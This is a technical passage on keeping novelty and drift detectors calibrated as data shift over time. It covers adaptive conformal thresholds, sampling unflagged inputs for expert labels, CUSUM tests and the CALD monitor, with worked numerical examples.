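Catching two of six attacks is weak evidence of decline, because a detector that still caught attacks at the earlier rate of 22 in 41 would catch two or fewer of six about 28% of the time. Koistinen and colleagues also count the attacks in the 2019 data inconsistently and note that the traffic data were incomplete. However, the failure of the sensor models and the growing reconstruction errors in the 2019 traffic also suggest decline. The researchers suspect that the plant's configuration had changed, so that the relationships the 2015 model had learned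 no longer held.

The toy calculation gives the same combination of few false alarms and many misses if novel inputs stay at a score of 3 while normal scores rise towards them. A team that reset the threshold perfectly every year would hold false alarms at 5%, but its miss rate would climb from 9% to 36% after ten years, 74% after twenty and 95% after thirty. Without the resets, the detector would have kept missing 9% while its false alarms grew. In this case, resetting the threshold prevents the extra false alarms but adds misses, which are harder to notice.

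Very low alarm rates also need long records. Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many for an industrial plant. With n normal windows in the reserve, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold that strict needs at least six months of normal windows, and the plant may change while the operators collect them.

### Thresholds that learn from outcomes

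When somebody eventually learns the truth about each input, much stronger guarantees are possible. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed level α with a running level α_t, and correct it after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The rule was designed for forecasts, where err_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 if it didn't. For a novelty detector that flags inputs with p-values up to α_t, err_t can be set to 1 when the detector flags a normal input and 0 when it lets one pass. Novel inputs leave α_t unchanged.

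With α = 0.05 and a step size γ of 0.005, each false alarm lowers the level by 0.00475, and each normal input that passes raises it by 0.00025. One false alarm therefore offsets 19 normal inputs that pass, and the level is steady only when 5% of normal inputs raise alarms.

The level can't run away. If it falls below zero, the detector flags nothing, so the level can only rise. Above 1, it flags everything, so the level must fall. Since the corrections can never add up to much more than 1, the errors have to balance out over time. After T outcomes,

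|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

In the example, the false-alarm rate is within 1.9 percentage points of 5% after 10,000 confirmed normal inputs and within 0.2 points after 100,000. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so it covers gradual drift, sudden jumps and changes made by an opponent. Errors in the threshold can't compound under this rule, because each one moves the level in the direction that corrects it.

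Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed level failed badly at times, such as for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule's error rate stayed within the variation expected by chance. They show results for four of the twelve shares they examined, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, and report that the adaptive rule did well on all twelve.

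*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. A detector could meet it while raising far too many alarms one month and far too few the next. A large step size γ follows drift quickly but makes the level swing, while a very small one behaves like a fixed threshold. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version that adapts to the size of the shift and limits errors over shorter periods.

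A share-price forecast can be checked automatically against the actual price every day, but a person usually has to check whether a novelty detector was right. If novel inputs are rare, people need to check only the alarms, because nearly every input that passes is normal and counts as a correct decision. Even then, there can be more alarms than people have time to check, as there are with new Android apps.

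Outcomes may also come late. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, study when to recalibrate or retrain a model that predicts loan defaults. Their yearly recalibration uses the previous year's loan outcomes, but many loans take longer than a year to be repaid or to default, so every correction reflects conditions from some years earlier.

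The rule of Gibbs and Candès also doesn't limit misses. Limiting them requires people to examine inputs that raised no alarm. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), experts label every flagged input and a small random share of the rest. The paper's "false positives" are novel inputs that the detector accepts as normal, so the method controls the miss rate, unlike the others described here. It estimates that rate from the labels, adds a margin for uncertainty and uses the result to adjust the threshold.

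When novelty is rare, operators learn little from this sampling for a long time. If experts check 1% of the unflagged inputs, each novel input they find represents about a hundred novel inputs that the detector missed. Suppose that 9,500 inputs go unflagged in a day and one in a thousand of them is novel. The experts would check 95, and on about nine days in ten they would find no novel inputs.

*ASAT* (2025) extends the approach by using the experts' labels to improve the score as well as the threshold, so it could repair a damaged ranking. It assumes that the labels are right, and its guarantees require a stable world. The paper proposes restarting the method whenever a test detects a change, which would give guarantees for each stable period, but steady drift would leave no stable periods.

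### Adding up small changes

A detector that scores each input separately can overlook a drift too small to make any one input look strange. Cumulative tests add the small deviations together. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give it as

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

where e_t is the quantity to watch, such as a novelty score, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance for harmless variation. The test raises an alarm when g_t passes a chosen limit.

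Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their average rises by 0.5. A threshold set for 5% false alarms now flags 13% of inputs, though no single score looks unusual. With k = 0.25, the sum grows by 0.25 per input on average, so a limit of 20 triggers the alarm after about 80 inputs. Without the shift, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and a false alarm occurs only about once in 300,000 inputs.

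At the toy calculation's rate of 0.1 a year, the average passes the allowance after two and a half years, and with many inputs the alarm would come sooner. This works only if the operators keep the original value of ν. If they update it every year along with the threshold, the drift never exceeds the allowance and the test raises no alarm for thirty years.

CUSUM did poorly in the one direct test. Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated moon landing, including a gradual change in how the lander moves. CUSUM's average AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing, and it was not the best at detecting gradual drift. One reason may be that a normal landing also changes from start to finish. Its scores tended to rise over time even on flights without a fault. Each flight lasted at most 500 steps, so the result is weak evidence about a stable process that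 drifts over years, but it does show how much CUSUM depends on a steady baseline.

The best detector of gradual drift in that test compared each movement with the predictions of several networks. It ranked movements well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but its threshold was so strict that the alarm came too late to be useful, on average 326 steps after the fault began, with only 334 steps left in the flight.

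CUSUM needs no labels once the operators have fixed its reference average, but it can't show whether a change is harmful, because the two worlds in Balachandran's proof would produce the same sums. People have to investigate each alarm and decide whether to reset the threshold, retrain the detector or look for something new in the stream.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to automate part of that decision for models that make predictions from tables of data. Their monitor, CALD, briefly trains the last part of the model to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch while still answering correctly on a set of old labelled examples. If the batch resembles the old data, these two goals conflict and the model makes more errors on the old examples. If the batch is unfamiliar in a way that makes the model's predictions uncertain, the goals conflict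 less, so a low error on the old examples is the warning sign.

On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. Its proof covers only very large shifts, and the condition the proof requires did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. CALD also needs its labelled examples to stay correct. For a model that predicts loan defaults, examples from thirty years ago might describe borrowers who would behave differently today, and CALD would then test new batches against labels that are no longer correct.
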